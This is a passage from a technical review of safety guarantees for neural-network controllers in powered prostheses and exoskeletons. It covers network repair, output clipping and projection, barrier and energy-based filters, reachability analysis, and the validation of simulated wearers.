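The main theorem is that if the solver finds weights that meet all its conditions, the repaired network satisfies the safety constraint on every repair sample. The proof takes one line because the constraint is one of those conditions. The theorem does not cover any other input. For example, the repaired neuron above gives 1.25 × 14 = 17.5 degrees for a tilt of 14, which is over the limit. Majd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise choosing samples that represent the inputs the device will receive.

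*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the method that alternates between repair and verification. The verifier searches a chosen set of inputs for violations, the solver repairs the network on any it finds, and the verifier checks again. For the neuron, a verifier that searches tilts up to 14 degrees would return 14. The next repair needs 14w ≤ 15, so w drops to about 1.07, and no tilt up to 14 degrees breaks the limit. But this also lowers the output at 8 degrees to 8.6, below its target of 12.

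If the loop ends and the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, the constraint holds for every input in the chosen set. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because a repair can create violations elsewhere, and a single layer may have no weights that satisfy every sample the verifier adds.

The researchers tested the loop on a fixed bound, using small boxes around recorded samples as the input sets. After one round of repair, the bound held throughout every box with a radius of 0.5. With a radius of 1, it held in 88 percent of the boxes after the second round and in all of them after the third. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs, but they all lie close to recorded walking. Bending down to tie a shoe would probably produce inputs outside every box. In principle, the set could include everything the sensors can measure, which would cover unseen inputs.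 But a larger set is harder to verify, and the repair may reduce accuracy more.

### Ten minutes on a powered ankle

Majd and colleagues recorded one healthy person walking without a prosthesis, taking 100 readings a second. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to predict the ankle angle from about a tenth of a second of thigh and shin readings, then repaired it with NNRepLayer using 150 samples. They used a separate set of 2,000 samples to test how well the repair carried over to new inputs. They compared NNRepLayer with retraining from scratch, with fine-tuning (brief extra training on the faulty samples), and with REASSURE, an earlier method that adds a small corrective network around each faulty input.

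| Constraint | Method | Violations repaired | New violations introduced | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | NNRepLayer | 99% | 0.09% | 233 s |
| | Retraining | 98% | 0.65% | 127 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 97% | 0.95% | 25 s |
| | REASSURE | 97% | 0% | 14 s |
| Rate limit | NNRepLayer | 98% | 0.19% | 112 s |
| | Retraining | 98% | 0.28% | 101 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 88% | 2.47% | 8 s |
| | REASSURE | 19% | 85% | 30 s |
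| If-then condition | NNRepLayer | 93% | 0.11% | 480 s |
| | Retraining | 76% | 0.12% | 180 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 72% | 0.27% | 18 s |
| | REASSURE | No solution | No solution | No solution |

These figures are averages over 50 runs. NNRepLayer did barely better than retraining on the fixed bound and the rate limit, but clearly better on the if-then condition, where it repaired 93 percent of violations compared with 76 percent for retraining. Retraining needs no special solver, but someone has to write acceptable targets for the faulty samples by hand.

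The theorem covers only the repair samples, so it doesn't rule out the 7 percent of violations that remained or the new ones. If real walking resembled the test set, a rate of 0.19 percent at 100 outputs a second would mean one violation about every five seconds. Majd and colleagues also measured how far the outputs exceeded the limits and found that the excess was close to zero, even for inputs far from the repair samples.

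The same person then walked on the prosthesis for 10 minutes using a bypass adapter, which only partly simulates an amputation. The device's weight and offset position made the gait slower and less symmetrical than in the training data, so the test included some unfamiliar inputs. The fixed bound and the rate limit both held throughout. The network produced about 60,000 outputs, but over only about 550 strides, so even if strides were independent, the results could not rule out a violation in about one in 180 strides. The researchers tested the if-then condition only in simulation and did not measure the walker's balance.

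### Degrees per step or per second

The rate limit has a problem with its units. Majd and colleagues write it as a limit on the difference between one output and the next,

|α(t) − α(t − 1)| ≤ 2

but label the 2 as degrees per second. If the controller runs at the recording rate of 100 steps a second, a change of 2 degrees per step is 200 degrees per second. One caption in the supplement gives the unit as radians per second instead.

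The tests almost certainly used the formula's limit of 2 degrees per step, not the 2 degrees per second on its label. At 2 degrees per second, the ankle would take 19 seconds to cross its permitted range of 38 degrees, which is too slow to walk on. At 2 degrees per step, it takes 0.19 seconds. The error does not affect the proof, which applies to the formula. But an engineer who copied the limit from the label into another controller would set it 100 times too low, and one who kept the formula but ran the controller at 500 steps a second instead of 100 would allow the ankle to move five times as fast.

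### Clipping the output instead

There is a much simpler way to enforce a fixed bound, which is to clip the output:

y = max(min(y<sub>raw</sub>, upper limit), lower limit)

Clipping the output takes two comparisons and works for every input, whatever the network's weights are. With the single neuron, clipping at 15 degrees leaves the outputs of 6 and 12 unchanged, lowers 18 to 15, and also gives 15 for a tilt of 14. Repairing the network changed the two good outputs and still allowed an output above 15 degrees for the tilt of 14. A rate limit is nearly as easy to enforce, because the software can clip each new command to within 2 degrees of the last one it sent.

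Repair has a modest advantage over clipping for these constraints. A repaired network can approach the limit along a smoother curve because the solver fits the whole movement with the limit in force, whereas a clip cuts off the top of the movement abruptly. Majd and colleagues did not compare their method with a clip, so it is unknown whether a wearer would notice the difference. A designer who wants the smoother curve can repair the network and then clip any remaining violations.

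Clipping each output separately is less suitable when a constraint links several outputs. *AI2STOW* (2025), a paper on loading container ships, notes that clipping is simple and efficient but applies only to box constraints, where each output has its own limits. Projection is more general and replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a battery can support a combined 100 newton-metres at the knee and ankle, and the network outputs 80 and 60. The nearest permitted pair is 60 and 40. *Pinet* (2025) builds projection into the network as a final layer, so every output lies in the permitted set by design. Its method requires the set to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two permitted outputs is also permitted.

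An if-then condition like the one for the ankle breaks that rule, because 1 and 3 degrees are permitted but 2 is not. *ShardNet* (2026) handles such cases by treating the permitted set as a union of convex pieces and using a classification network to characterise the projection. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by correcting the output in repeated small steps, which under certain conditions brings it as close to the permitted set as the designer wants. The correction also runs during training, so the network learns to work with it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers trained by trial and error.

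Projection layers can therefore enforce all three forms of constraint without relying on repair samples. However, they require that some permitted output always exists, and combining constraints can leave none. Suppose the ankle is at 2 degrees when the thigh enters the range where ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees are forbidden, and the rate limit is 0.5 degrees per step. The next output must lie between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees, but that whole range is forbidden.

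Verification is still useful for constraints that relate the network's outputs for different inputs. A designer might require that a 2-degree sensor slip never change the ankle command by more than 3 degrees. A verifier can check this by comparing the network's outputs for the correct and slipped readings across a whole range. A clip cannot enforce it because only the slipped reading is available when the clip is applied.

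### Permitted outputs that trip the wearer

An output can satisfy every constraint and still cause a fall. In the earlier example of an ankle in mid-swing, turning the foot down by 8 degrees brought the toe to the ground. The fixed bound of −14 to 24 degrees permits that angle at any time, including mid-swing, whether toe-down is positive or negative. The rate limit lets the ankle reach it from a neutral position in four steps, or 40 milliseconds.

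Tightening the fixed bound would not help, because the toe has to point down at push-off. The designer needs an if-then condition, such as no more than 5 degrees of toe-down while the foot is in the air. But the ankle network's inputs come only from the thigh and shin, and none of them directly measures whether the foot is on the ground. A constraint can refer only to quantities that the controller measures or computes, so adding a load sensor may improve safety more here than a stronger proof would.

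The ankle may also not reach the angle the network commands. If the PD controller has a stiffness of 5 newton-metres per degree and the wearer's weight applies 50 newton-metres, the joint settles 10 degrees away from its target, so a command of 24 degrees could leave it at 34. Majd and colleagues wanted the ankle to stay in its range whether the motor or the wearer moved it, but a bound on the command cannot stop the wearer's weight from pushing the joint further.

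Output guarantees still rule out gross faults, such as the toy knee network's command to bend 190 degrees, with little or no effect on ordinary walking. But the most dangerous errors are commands that would be normal at another moment, so a constraint that excludes them has to account for when a command is given as well as the command itself.

### Constraining the consequences

A guarantee can be tied more closely to actual harm by constraining a predicted effect of the network's output. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) trained a second network to predict how the leg will move and how hard the heel will press on the insole over the next 30 steps of the controller. The ankle network was then repaired so that the predicted pressure at four heel sensors stayed below 50 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure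 stayed within this limit when one person walked on the prosthesis, even with a version of the ankle network that received no pressure readings.

This repair can change several layers at once and handled networks with 512 units per layer. It replaces the exact solver with ordinary training, using a penalty that rises until every training sample meets the constraint. The result still applies only to those samples, and now only to the predicted pressure. In offline tests, the repair removed at least 99 percent of violations. The researchers also used the method to steer a simulated robot around a hospital. The robot did worse when its collision predictor was less accurate, and below 96 percent accuracy it reached its goal in fewer than 90 percent of trips. The paper also repeats the unit problem, labelling a limit of 5 degrees between steps as degrees per second.

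A prediction helps only if there is still time to act on it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that blocking the last unsafe action is not enough, because the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier. Their example is a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Similarly, if a prosthetic knee is bent too far when the foot lands, the mistake happened during swing, and there may be no permitted torque at landing that can correct it.

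ReachECO calculates every state that the controller and the machine could reach together. If any of these states is unsafe, it works backwards to the latest point at which a different action would have avoided the danger. It is designed for controllers that divide their inputs into cells and give one output per cell, so a repair can change a few cells and leave the rest unchanged. Given only the definition of a collision, it repaired all five controllers tested in a simulated cruise-control task, taking about 19 seconds for each.

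Another of their experiments shows what a proof can add to testing. A simulated car behaved safely in all 1,000 trial runs, but the verifier could not rule out a violation after three steps. After ReachECO changed 39 cells, the proof succeeded. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the original danger was real. The trial runs may have missed a rare failure, or the verifier's rough bounds may have included states the car could never reach.

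These results cover simple machines. The cruise-control task has only two variables, distance and relative speed, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling up to more variables the most important remaining challenge. The method also needs equations for how the machine moves, which for a worn device would have to include the wearer. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with the same requirement, which updates an existing safety proof when a new obstacle appears after deployment. The repairs took tens of seconds on average and lowered the controllers' performance score by 16 percent.

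### How large the networks can be

Verifying a network as small as the one in the ankle is now feasible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on a common set of problems. One group of problems uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. Some of these problems originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The ankle network has only about 3,500 weights, but it has around 40 inputs.

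The number of inputs and the size of the region can matter more than the number of weights. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It settled every problem in one group whose networks had up to 37 million weights but no more than 308 inputs, and 80 percent of the problems for one set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs. The input window in the earlier example has 2,500 numbers, nearly as many as those classifiers. The image problems also cover only tiny changes to one picture, whereas a leg controller needs a guarantee that covers all the ways its wearer might move.

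Repair is harder than verification because the solver has to find new weights as well as check the outputs. The largest network that Majd and colleagues repaired with the exact method had 256 units in each hidden layer. They used 1,000 samples and stopped the solver after 10 hours. The best solution it had found by then removed every violation in the test set. In a layer of 64 units, changing only 10 units gave nearly as good a result in 30 minutes as changing the whole layer did in six hours. But they appear to have picked those 10 by first solving a version of the full problem, and some random choices of units gave no solution.

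When a device's controller adapts to the wearer, verification run time matters as much as network size, because a proof applies to only one set of weights. Every update to the network would need a new check and possibly a new repair.

A proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the main track of the competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Rounding is another problem, because many tools treat arithmetic as exact, while a real processor rounds numbers. For an ankle angle, a developer can easily allow for this by proving a limit of 23.9 degrees where 24 is required. Faults in the verifier are harder to guard against. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof whenever it reports that a property holds.

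## Guarantees about the person and the device together

A closed-loop guarantee is a proof about how the wearer and the device move together. Output guarantees, such as those obtained by repairing a network, cover only the command. To go further, a designer needs an equation for the motion. For one joint, it is

J × acceleration = τ<sub>device</sub> + τ<sub>human</sub> + τ<sub>load</sub>

where J is the limb's moment of inertia and τ<sub>load</sub> covers gravity and contact with the ground.

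Suppose an exoskeleton applies 10 newton-metres to straighten a swinging knee, and the shin and foot have a moment of inertia of 0.4 kg·m². Ignoring the load, the knee accelerates at 25 radians per second squared if the wearer's muscles are relaxed. If the muscles resist with 10 newton-metres, the knee doesn't accelerate at all, and if they help with 10 newton-metres, the acceleration doubles.

The designer can measure J and choose the device's torque, but cannot choose the wearer's. Sensors may measure the wearer's current torque, but a proof also has to cover what the wearer does next. In *Model-Dependent Prosthesis Control with Interaction Force Estimation*, Gehlhar and Ames (2020) name these unknown human dynamics as the main obstacle to model-based prosthesis control. For exoskeletons, Liu and colleagues add flexible transmissions and changing foot contact as sources of uncertainty.

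Every closed-loop guarantee depends on an assumption about the person. Of the main methods, passivity limits the energy a device can add, barrier and Lyapunov functions restrict its commands, and reachability computes every state the person and device could enter together.

### Limiting the energy a device can add

A system is passive if its stored energy E never rises faster than energy comes in from outside:

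dE/dt ≤ τ<sub>human</sub> × ω

where ω is the joint's speed. If the wearer's muscles supply 10 watts, the energy of the leg and device together can rise by at most 10 joules per second, so the device cannot build up a violent oscillation on its own. The appeal of this condition is that it holds whatever the wearer does.

Robert Gregg's group at the University of Michigan has used passivity in a method called energy shaping, in which the motors change how the leg responds, as if gravity were weaker or springs were attached. *Optimally Biomimetic Passivity-Based Control of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Lin, Divekar and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the knee and ankle. The controller is a fixed formula and uses no neural network. Its coefficients were fitted to the joint torques of able-bodied people.

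The strictest version of the proof requires the formula to use only the angles of the motorised joints, which makes the device behave much like a set of springs. Lin and colleagues also let the formula use the leg's tilt. In simulation, the controller then reproduced 73.4 percent of the variation in able-bodied torque, up from 68.1 percent. But using the tilt also let energy enter by a second route, which they call a "power leak". They proved passivity with this leak counted as an input, and consider it small in practice compared with the wearer's own power.

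Passivity alone doesn't prevent the wearer from falling. To prove stability, Lin and colleagues assume that the wearer's muscles act like springs and dampers around a fixed posture and compensate for the leak. Under these assumptions, the wearer and device stay near their resting state but may not return to it. The wearer must still keep their balance, so Lin and colleagues consider the controller unsuitable for people with paraplegia.

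The team tested the controller on five able-bodied people but analysed only three, because a foot sensor failed with the other two and caused unusual torques. They noticed the failure only after the experiment. The controller multiplies its torque by the measured ground force, but the proof assumes that the added energy depends only on angles, so it doesn't cover a faulty force reading.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Energy Shaping Control for a Backdrivable Hip Exoskeleton*, tested a hip version on two able-bodied people. Muscle effort fell in most tasks, but one participant's buttock muscle worked significantly harder on level ground, as did a hamstring during downhill walking. The researchers suggest that the motor was resisting the wearer. Passivity permits this resistance because it removes energy, and it also permits a locked knee, which can trip the wearer in mid-swing.

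A simple energy limit has a similar weakness. In the earlier ankle example, the push-off burst did 12 joules of work. The weaker burst that brought the toe down in mid-swing needed only 4 × 0.13 ≈ 0.5 joules, so any limit high enough to allow the push-off also allows the trip.

### An energy allowance for a learned controller

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, applied passivity to an arm exoskeleton with a learned controller. A network trained by reinforcement learning moves the muscles of a simulated arm to match the wearer's movements, and the exoskeleton supplies a torque based on the result. The software tracks energy in an "energy tank", which fills when the wearer puts energy into the device and drains when the device gives energy back. A motor delivering 10 newton-metres at 1 radian per second would empty a tank holding 3 joules in 0.3 seconds.

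As the tank empties, the controller stops following the learned torque and compensates only for the exoskeleton's own weight and friction. In one test, the elbow's tank started nearly empty, and the learned assistance began after about 14 seconds, once the wearer had refilled it by pushing the joint. Losing assistance is tolerable in an arm that the wearer can move unaided, but in a prosthetic knee, an empty tank could remove support mid-step.

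The proof that the device is passive holds for any torque the network requests. The separate proof that it settles on the requested torque assumes that its surroundings, including the wearer, always dissipate energy, but the wearer's muscles can also add energy. Chen and colleagues tested five people and found that muscle activity fell by up to 48 percent in one task compared with wearing no exoskeleton.

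### Filtering a command near a joint limit

A control barrier function turns a limit on the joint's motion into a limit on the controller's command. Suppose an ankle must not go beyond 24 degrees. The remaining gap is h = 24 − θ, and the filter requires

ω ≤ γh

where γ is a rate constant that the designer chooses. If the ankle is at 20 degrees and γ is 5 per second, it may move towards the limit at no more than 5 × 4 = 20 degrees per second. At 23 degrees it may move at 5 degrees per second, and at 24 it must stop. The filter leaves the learned controller's command alone when it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest one that does.

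The filter needs no information about how the network works. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) makes the same point about a filter that limits a robot arm's kinetic energy. If the arm's effective mass is 4 kilograms, a limit of 0.5 joules keeps its speed at or below 0.5 metres per second, whatever the learned controller commands.

A motor that applies torque changes the joint's acceleration, and its speed and angle change only afterwards. As *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) explains, the filter then needs a second condition that takes the speed of approach into account. If both conditions use the same γ, the result is

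acceleration ≤ γ²h − 2γω

Putting this into the joint equation gives

τ<sub>device</sub> ≤ J(γ²h − 2γω) − τ<sub>human</sub> − τ<sub>load</sub>

The filter cannot predict τ<sub>human</sub>, so it has to allow for the largest torque the wearer might apply towards the limit.

If a foot in the air has a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg·m² and is at rest midway between limits of −14 and 24 degrees, the gap on each side is 19 degrees, or 0.33 radians. If we ignore gravity and set γ to 50 per second, the combined torque of the motor and the wearer may reach about 41.5 newton-metres in either direction.

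| Largest torque the wearer might apply (N·m) | Motor torque the filter permits (N·m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 41.5 in either direction |
| 10 | Up to 31.5 in either direction |
| 40 | Up to 1.5 in either direction |
| 50 | None |

In the last row, the upper limit requires the motor to apply at least 8.5 newton-metres in one direction and the lower limit requires at least as much in the other, so no torque satisfies both. With γ at 5 per second, this conflict would arise if the wearer could apply more than about 0.4 newton-metres.

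A bound that covers every wearer and activity can therefore rule out useful assistance. Push-off takes about 120 newton-metres, so with a single bound for the whole stride, this filter would permit no torque in mid-swing. The designer could set a smaller bound for swing if the device can reliably detect ground contact. A higher γ also gives the motor more freedom, because the filter can then brake later and harder. However, the motor can enforce the limit only if it is strong enough to overcome the wearer's push.

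Some models describe the person by stiffness instead of maximum torque. *Robust Estimator-Based Safety Verification* (2019) treats the wearer of a simple exoskeleton as a spring with a stiffness between 4 and 12, and designs one safety check for the whole range. This assumption is less cautious than a torque limit because a spring only reacts to movement, so the model leaves out voluntary movements such as a kick.

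### Virtual guides on a walking exoskeleton

In *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019) used a barrier filter on Atalante, a self-balancing exoskeleton made by Wandercraft. A neural network supplies the planned path of each joint. The filter lets the wearer move the hip and knee of the swinging leg freely within a band, called a virtual guide, around that path.

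The researchers measured the largest joint torques their participants could produce and used them as the bounds on τ<sub>human</sub>. While the exoskeleton walks, the software repeatedly simulates the rest of the step under a backup PD controller, once for each extreme of the wearer's torque. The closer the worst predicted motion comes to the edge of the guide, the more of the backup controller's torque the filter applies.

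Eight able-bodied people walked with guides 4 degrees wide on either side of the path. In the four trials plotted for one participant, the joints stayed inside the guides whether the person walked actively or let the exoskeleton do the work. The theory covers a simplified model that treats each joint separately and assumes the wearer's torque stays within the measured range. A patient's muscle spasm might produce torque above a limit measured during voluntary effort.

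A filter can also spoil the movement while keeping the joint within its limits. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that such filters can trap a system in a repeating cycle or at an unwanted resting point. For example, a knee that stops halfway through swing stays within its angle limits but may leave the foot too low to clear the ground.

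### A prosthetic knee that measures the wearer's forces

A Lyapunov function, V, measures how far a system is from its intended motion. It is zero when the system is on target and positive otherwise. If the controller can always make V fall fast enough, the error shrinks towards zero.

Gehlhar, Yang and Ames used this method on a powered prosthetic knee at Caltech in *Powered Prosthesis Locomotion on Varying Terrains* (2021). A load cell between the prosthesis and the wearer measures the force from the body, and a pressure-sensing insole measures the vertical force from the ground. At each time step, the software looks for a knee torque that makes V fall fast enough. In an exoskeleton, a load cell at the straps would miss part of the wearer's effort, because the muscles act directly on the same joint as the motor.

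These measurements complete the equations for the prosthesis but not for the rest of the body. The proof that the whole person walks stably therefore assumes that the human body stabilises itself. Gehlhar and colleagues base this assumption on research suggesting that biological walkers have stable rhythms, and on the prosthesis following a human-like path. The assumption may not hold for someone who is already stumbling.

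They tested the knee on two people without amputations, using a bypass adapter. One of them also walked on an outdoor track, grass and a sidewalk. Across the four surfaces, the error in knee angle during stance was 31 to 50 percent lower than with the same controller without force sensors. It was also lower than with the method of Gehlhar and Ames, which estimates the socket forces instead of measuring them.

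V sometimes fell more slowly than the stability condition required. The software allows this because the motor's torque limits can make the condition impossible to meet. Gehlhar and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the person and device together can still be stable in the weaker sense that bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations. The experiment measured how well the knee followed its path and did not test whether the walkers could recover their balance. The controller used no neural network, and the proof-based method controlled only the knee.

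### A learned stiffness with a limit on how fast it rises

*Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a Lyapunov function with a network trained entirely on simulated people. The elbow exoskeleton uses variable impedance control, which makes it act like a spring of adjustable stiffness K that pulls the joint towards a moving target. The network predicts the target and K from the joint's recent motion and a written description of the task.

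Changing the stiffness of a stretched spring can add energy. A spring with a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, stretched by 0.5 radians, stores ½ × 20 × 0.5² = 2.5 joules. If the network suddenly doubles the stiffness, the stored energy doubles to 5 joules, and the motor has to supply the difference. The framework therefore limits how fast K can rise:

dK/dt ≤ 2(D/M)K

where D is the damping and M the inertia that the controller imitates. If D/M is 5 per second, the stiffness needs at least 0.07 seconds to double. It may fall instantly. A rate limiter enforces this rule on the network's output, so the rule holds even if the network's prediction is poor.

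The paper presents the result as a guarantee for the person and exoskeleton together, but the proof in its appendix sets the torque between them to zero, so it shows only that the error stays bounded when nobody is pushing. If the wearer pushes steadily with 10 newton-metres against a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, the joint settles 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, from its target. Even without a wearer, if the stiffness rises at exactly the maximum permitted rate, the function V in the proof stays constant, and the proof no longer shows that the motion settles.

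Ma and colleagues tried the controller on nine tasks, from hand gestures to carrying a load, with an average error of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. They measured energy use in only one person, who moved 10-kilogram loads for 10 minutes in each condition. The person used 10.9 percent less energy with the new controller than without the exoskeleton, and 8.0 percent less with an existing method. But the person also moved fewer boxes with the exoskeleton: 64 with the new controller and 62 with the existing method, compared with 67 without it. If the pace was steady, the energy saved per box was about 6.7 percent with the new controller and 0.6 percent with the existing method. These results are an early indication of benefit, but they cannot establish that the device is safe for other wearers.

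### Computing every state the pair could enter

ReachECO applied reachability analysis to simulated cars. For a worn device, the analysis also has to cover a range of possible human torques or body measurements. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), which concerns robot arms near people, notes that the exact set of reachable states generally cannot be computed. Engineers instead compute a larger set that contains it.

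The same foot is now at 20 degrees and moving towards the 24-degree limit at 10 degrees per second, with the motor off. If the wearer can apply up to 1 newton-metre in either direction, the ankle will be between 19.1 and 21.9 degrees after 50 milliseconds. If the wearer can apply up to 5 newton-metres, the range grows to between 13.3 and 27.7 degrees, and the analysis can no longer rule out a violation.

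Narvaez-Aroche, Packard and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-To-Stand Movement*, studied a powered leg orthosis that helps its user stand up from a chair. They modelled the user and device together as three rigid links whose weights and lengths were uncertain. Their controller calculates the hip motor's torque and the forces the user's arms should apply through crutches. The simulation assumes that the user applies exactly those forces, although the device cannot control them.

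They estimated the reachable set by sampling possible bodies and devices, then searching for cases that broke their estimates. This search can miss cases, so it gives no formal guarantee. Narvaez-Aroche and colleagues describe an alternative that gives one, but consider its bounds too conservative to be very useful. A later paper, *Robust Control of the Sit-to-Stand Movement for a Powered Lower Limb Orthosis* (2018), used 500 randomly chosen sets of parameters. Even if all 500 behaved well, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 0.6 percent of the possible combinations fail.

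### Joints within limits, body falling

A person can fall even when every joint stays within its permitted range. Wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton needed more help from the operator behind them to keep it stable as Gurriet and colleagues reduced its assistance and widened the guides. The researchers planned to add a separate balance controller.

The earlier model of a tipping body also shows what a joint limit leaves out. Suppose the body's centre of mass is 1 metre high, 5 centimetres behind the front edge of the foot and moving forward at 0.3 metres per second. The body will tip past the edge unless the person steps or grabs something if

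x + v√(h/g) > 0

where x is the position relative to the edge (negative when behind it), v is the forward speed and h is again the height of the centre of mass. Here the result is −5 + 9.6 = 4.6 centimetres, so the body tips. The same joint angles would be safe if the person were standing still. A barrier function could limit this quantity instead of an angle, but the device would have to estimate the motion of the whole body, including the parts it isn't attached to.

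Holmes, Danforth and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the limits of human stability during motion*, came closer to analysing balance itself. They used reachability to compute a "stability basin" for each person, the set of positions and speeds from which that person can finish standing up without stepping or sitting back down. They modelled the body as a single mass and used each person's successful attempts to estimate the range of forces that person could apply.

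Eleven people stood up while motor-driven cables sometimes pulled them forwards or backwards. The basins correctly predicted more than 90 percent of the failed attempts and more than 95 percent of the successful ones. This is strong evidence that a model fitted to one person can predict loss of balance, but it is not a guarantee, because the basins could miss up to one failure in ten. Each basin also applies to only one person and one way of standing up, and nobody in the experiment wore an assistive device.

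## Whether models of the wearer can be validated

Closed-loop proofs rely on a simple assumption about the wearer, such as a limit on muscle torque. A musculoskeletal simulation replaces that assumption with a detailed model of the wearer's bones, muscles and the controller that activates the muscles. Developers can use such a model to train a learned controller before trying it on people. They could also test a finished controller on simulated wearers instead of people, which is most tempting for falls. The model must be much more accurate for the second use, because no human trial follows that could expose a mistake.

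### Verification, validation and context of use

Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly and estimates the numerical error. For example, an engineer can halve the time step and rerun the simulation. If the result barely changes, the numerical error is probably small. Validation checks whether the equations describe the real world accurately enough, which requires measurements. A simulated knee that works as a plain hinge can pass every verification check and still fail validation, because a real knee also slides as it bends.

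How accurate a model must be depends on the decision it informs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built its 2018 standard, V&V 40, around this idea, and the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) takes the same approach. In a webinar of the same title, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) defines the context of use as the model's role and scope in answering a specific question about the real world. The question must be narrower than "Is the device safe?" For a powered knee, it might be whether the toe clears the ground by at least 1 centimetre when the wearer steps from level ground onto a 5-degree ramp.

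The manufacturer then assesses model risk, the possibility that a wrong result from the model leads to a decision that harms someone. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be. Pathmanathan's scale for bench tests runs from a single sample, through several, to a statistically relevant number. The FDA does not prescribe how much credibility a model needs.

Training a hip exoskeleton controller in simulation carries little model risk if its developers then test it on healthy people with an emergency stop, because a poor simulation will probably just make the controller assist badly. Using the same simulation to replace fall tests carries far more risk, so a model that is good enough for training may not be good enough to replace those tests.

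The FDA's guidance covers physics-based models and the physics-based parts of hybrid models, but not standalone machine learning. Most simulated wearers are hybrids, with physics for the muscles and bones and a neural network in place of the nervous system. The guidance therefore seems to apply more clearly to the muscles than to the network that determines how the simulated person reacts to a stumble.

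### What a simulated wearer contains

The body consists of rigid segments connected by joints, with muscles pulling across them. Most models use a Hill-type muscle. Ratnakumar, Tohfafarosh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Assistance Reduces Squat Effort with a Modular Hip-Knee Exoskeleton*, give its force as

F = F<sub>0</sub>[a f<sub>L</sub> f<sub>V</sub> + f<sub>P</sub>]

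F<sub>0</sub> is the muscle's maximum force and a is its activation, from 0 to 1. The factors f<sub>L</sub> and f<sub>V</sub> account for the muscle's length and speed, and f<sub>P</sub> for its passive tension when stretched. If F<sub>0</sub> is 2,000 newtons, a is 0.3, f<sub>L</sub> is 0.9, f<sub>V</sub> is 0.8 and f<sub>P</sub> is 0.02, the force is 472 newtons. That produces about 19 newton-metres at a joint if the muscle pulls 4 centimetres from the joint's axis. If the wearer's muscle is 30 percent weaker than the model assumes, the same activation produces about 13 newton-metres. Nobody can measure F<sub>0</sub> separately for dozens of muscles in a living person, so modellers start from generic values and scale them.

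Reflexes are harder to model. In *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Tagliaferri and Kang (2026) trained a network to move a simulated person standing on a treadmill whose belt jerks backward. At each time step, the network receives 523 numbers describing the body and the motion it should copy, including the recorded motion for the next 200 milliseconds. The simulated person therefore has advance information about the recovery that no real person has.

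Developers also have to guess the wearer's goals, which they express as a weighted sum of rewards and penalties. In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Park, Song and Kang reward walking at a target speed with a steady head and penalise muscle effort, heavy knee loads and falls. A wearer who is afraid of falling might accept much more effort for a little more stability, which would require different weights. Tagliaferri and Kang reduced the effort penalty for one second after each jerk so that the simulated muscles could respond strongly enough.

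The link between device and body is often the crudest part of these models. Many apply an ideal torque directly to the joint, as if the motor were inside it. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) does this at the hip, knee and ankle. *UniExo* (2026) models the exoskeleton's actual shape but fixes the belt rigidly to the pelvis and aligns the device's axes exactly with the hips. A model with perfect alignment cannot reproduce the hazard of misalignment, which was the reported cause of both fractures in the review by He and colleagues described earlier.

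A more realistic option is to model the straps and flesh as a linear spring, as Ma and colleagues did with a stiffness fitted to data. Suppose a cuff 30 centimetres below the hip transmits 12 newton-metres by applying a force of 40 newtons. With a stiffness of 4,000 newtons per metre, the cuff shifts by 1 centimetre, and the angles of the device and thigh differ by about 2 degrees. With 1,000 newtons per metre, they differ by nearly 8 degrees. Real straps also slip and go slack, which a linear spring does not reproduce.

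### Savings measured on real people

Controllers trained on simulated wearers can save real people energy. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a model with 208 muscles and a linear spring between the body and a hip exoskeleton. They trained three networks together, one to imitate recorded motion, one to coordinate the muscles and one to command the exoskeleton. The recordings came from one person and lasted 10 seconds for each activity. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor, and the finished controller needed only the angle and speed of each thigh as input.

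The researchers then tested the controller on eight able-bodied people in each activity, without tuning it. They estimated energy use above resting level from the participants' breathing and compared it with energy use without an exoskeleton.

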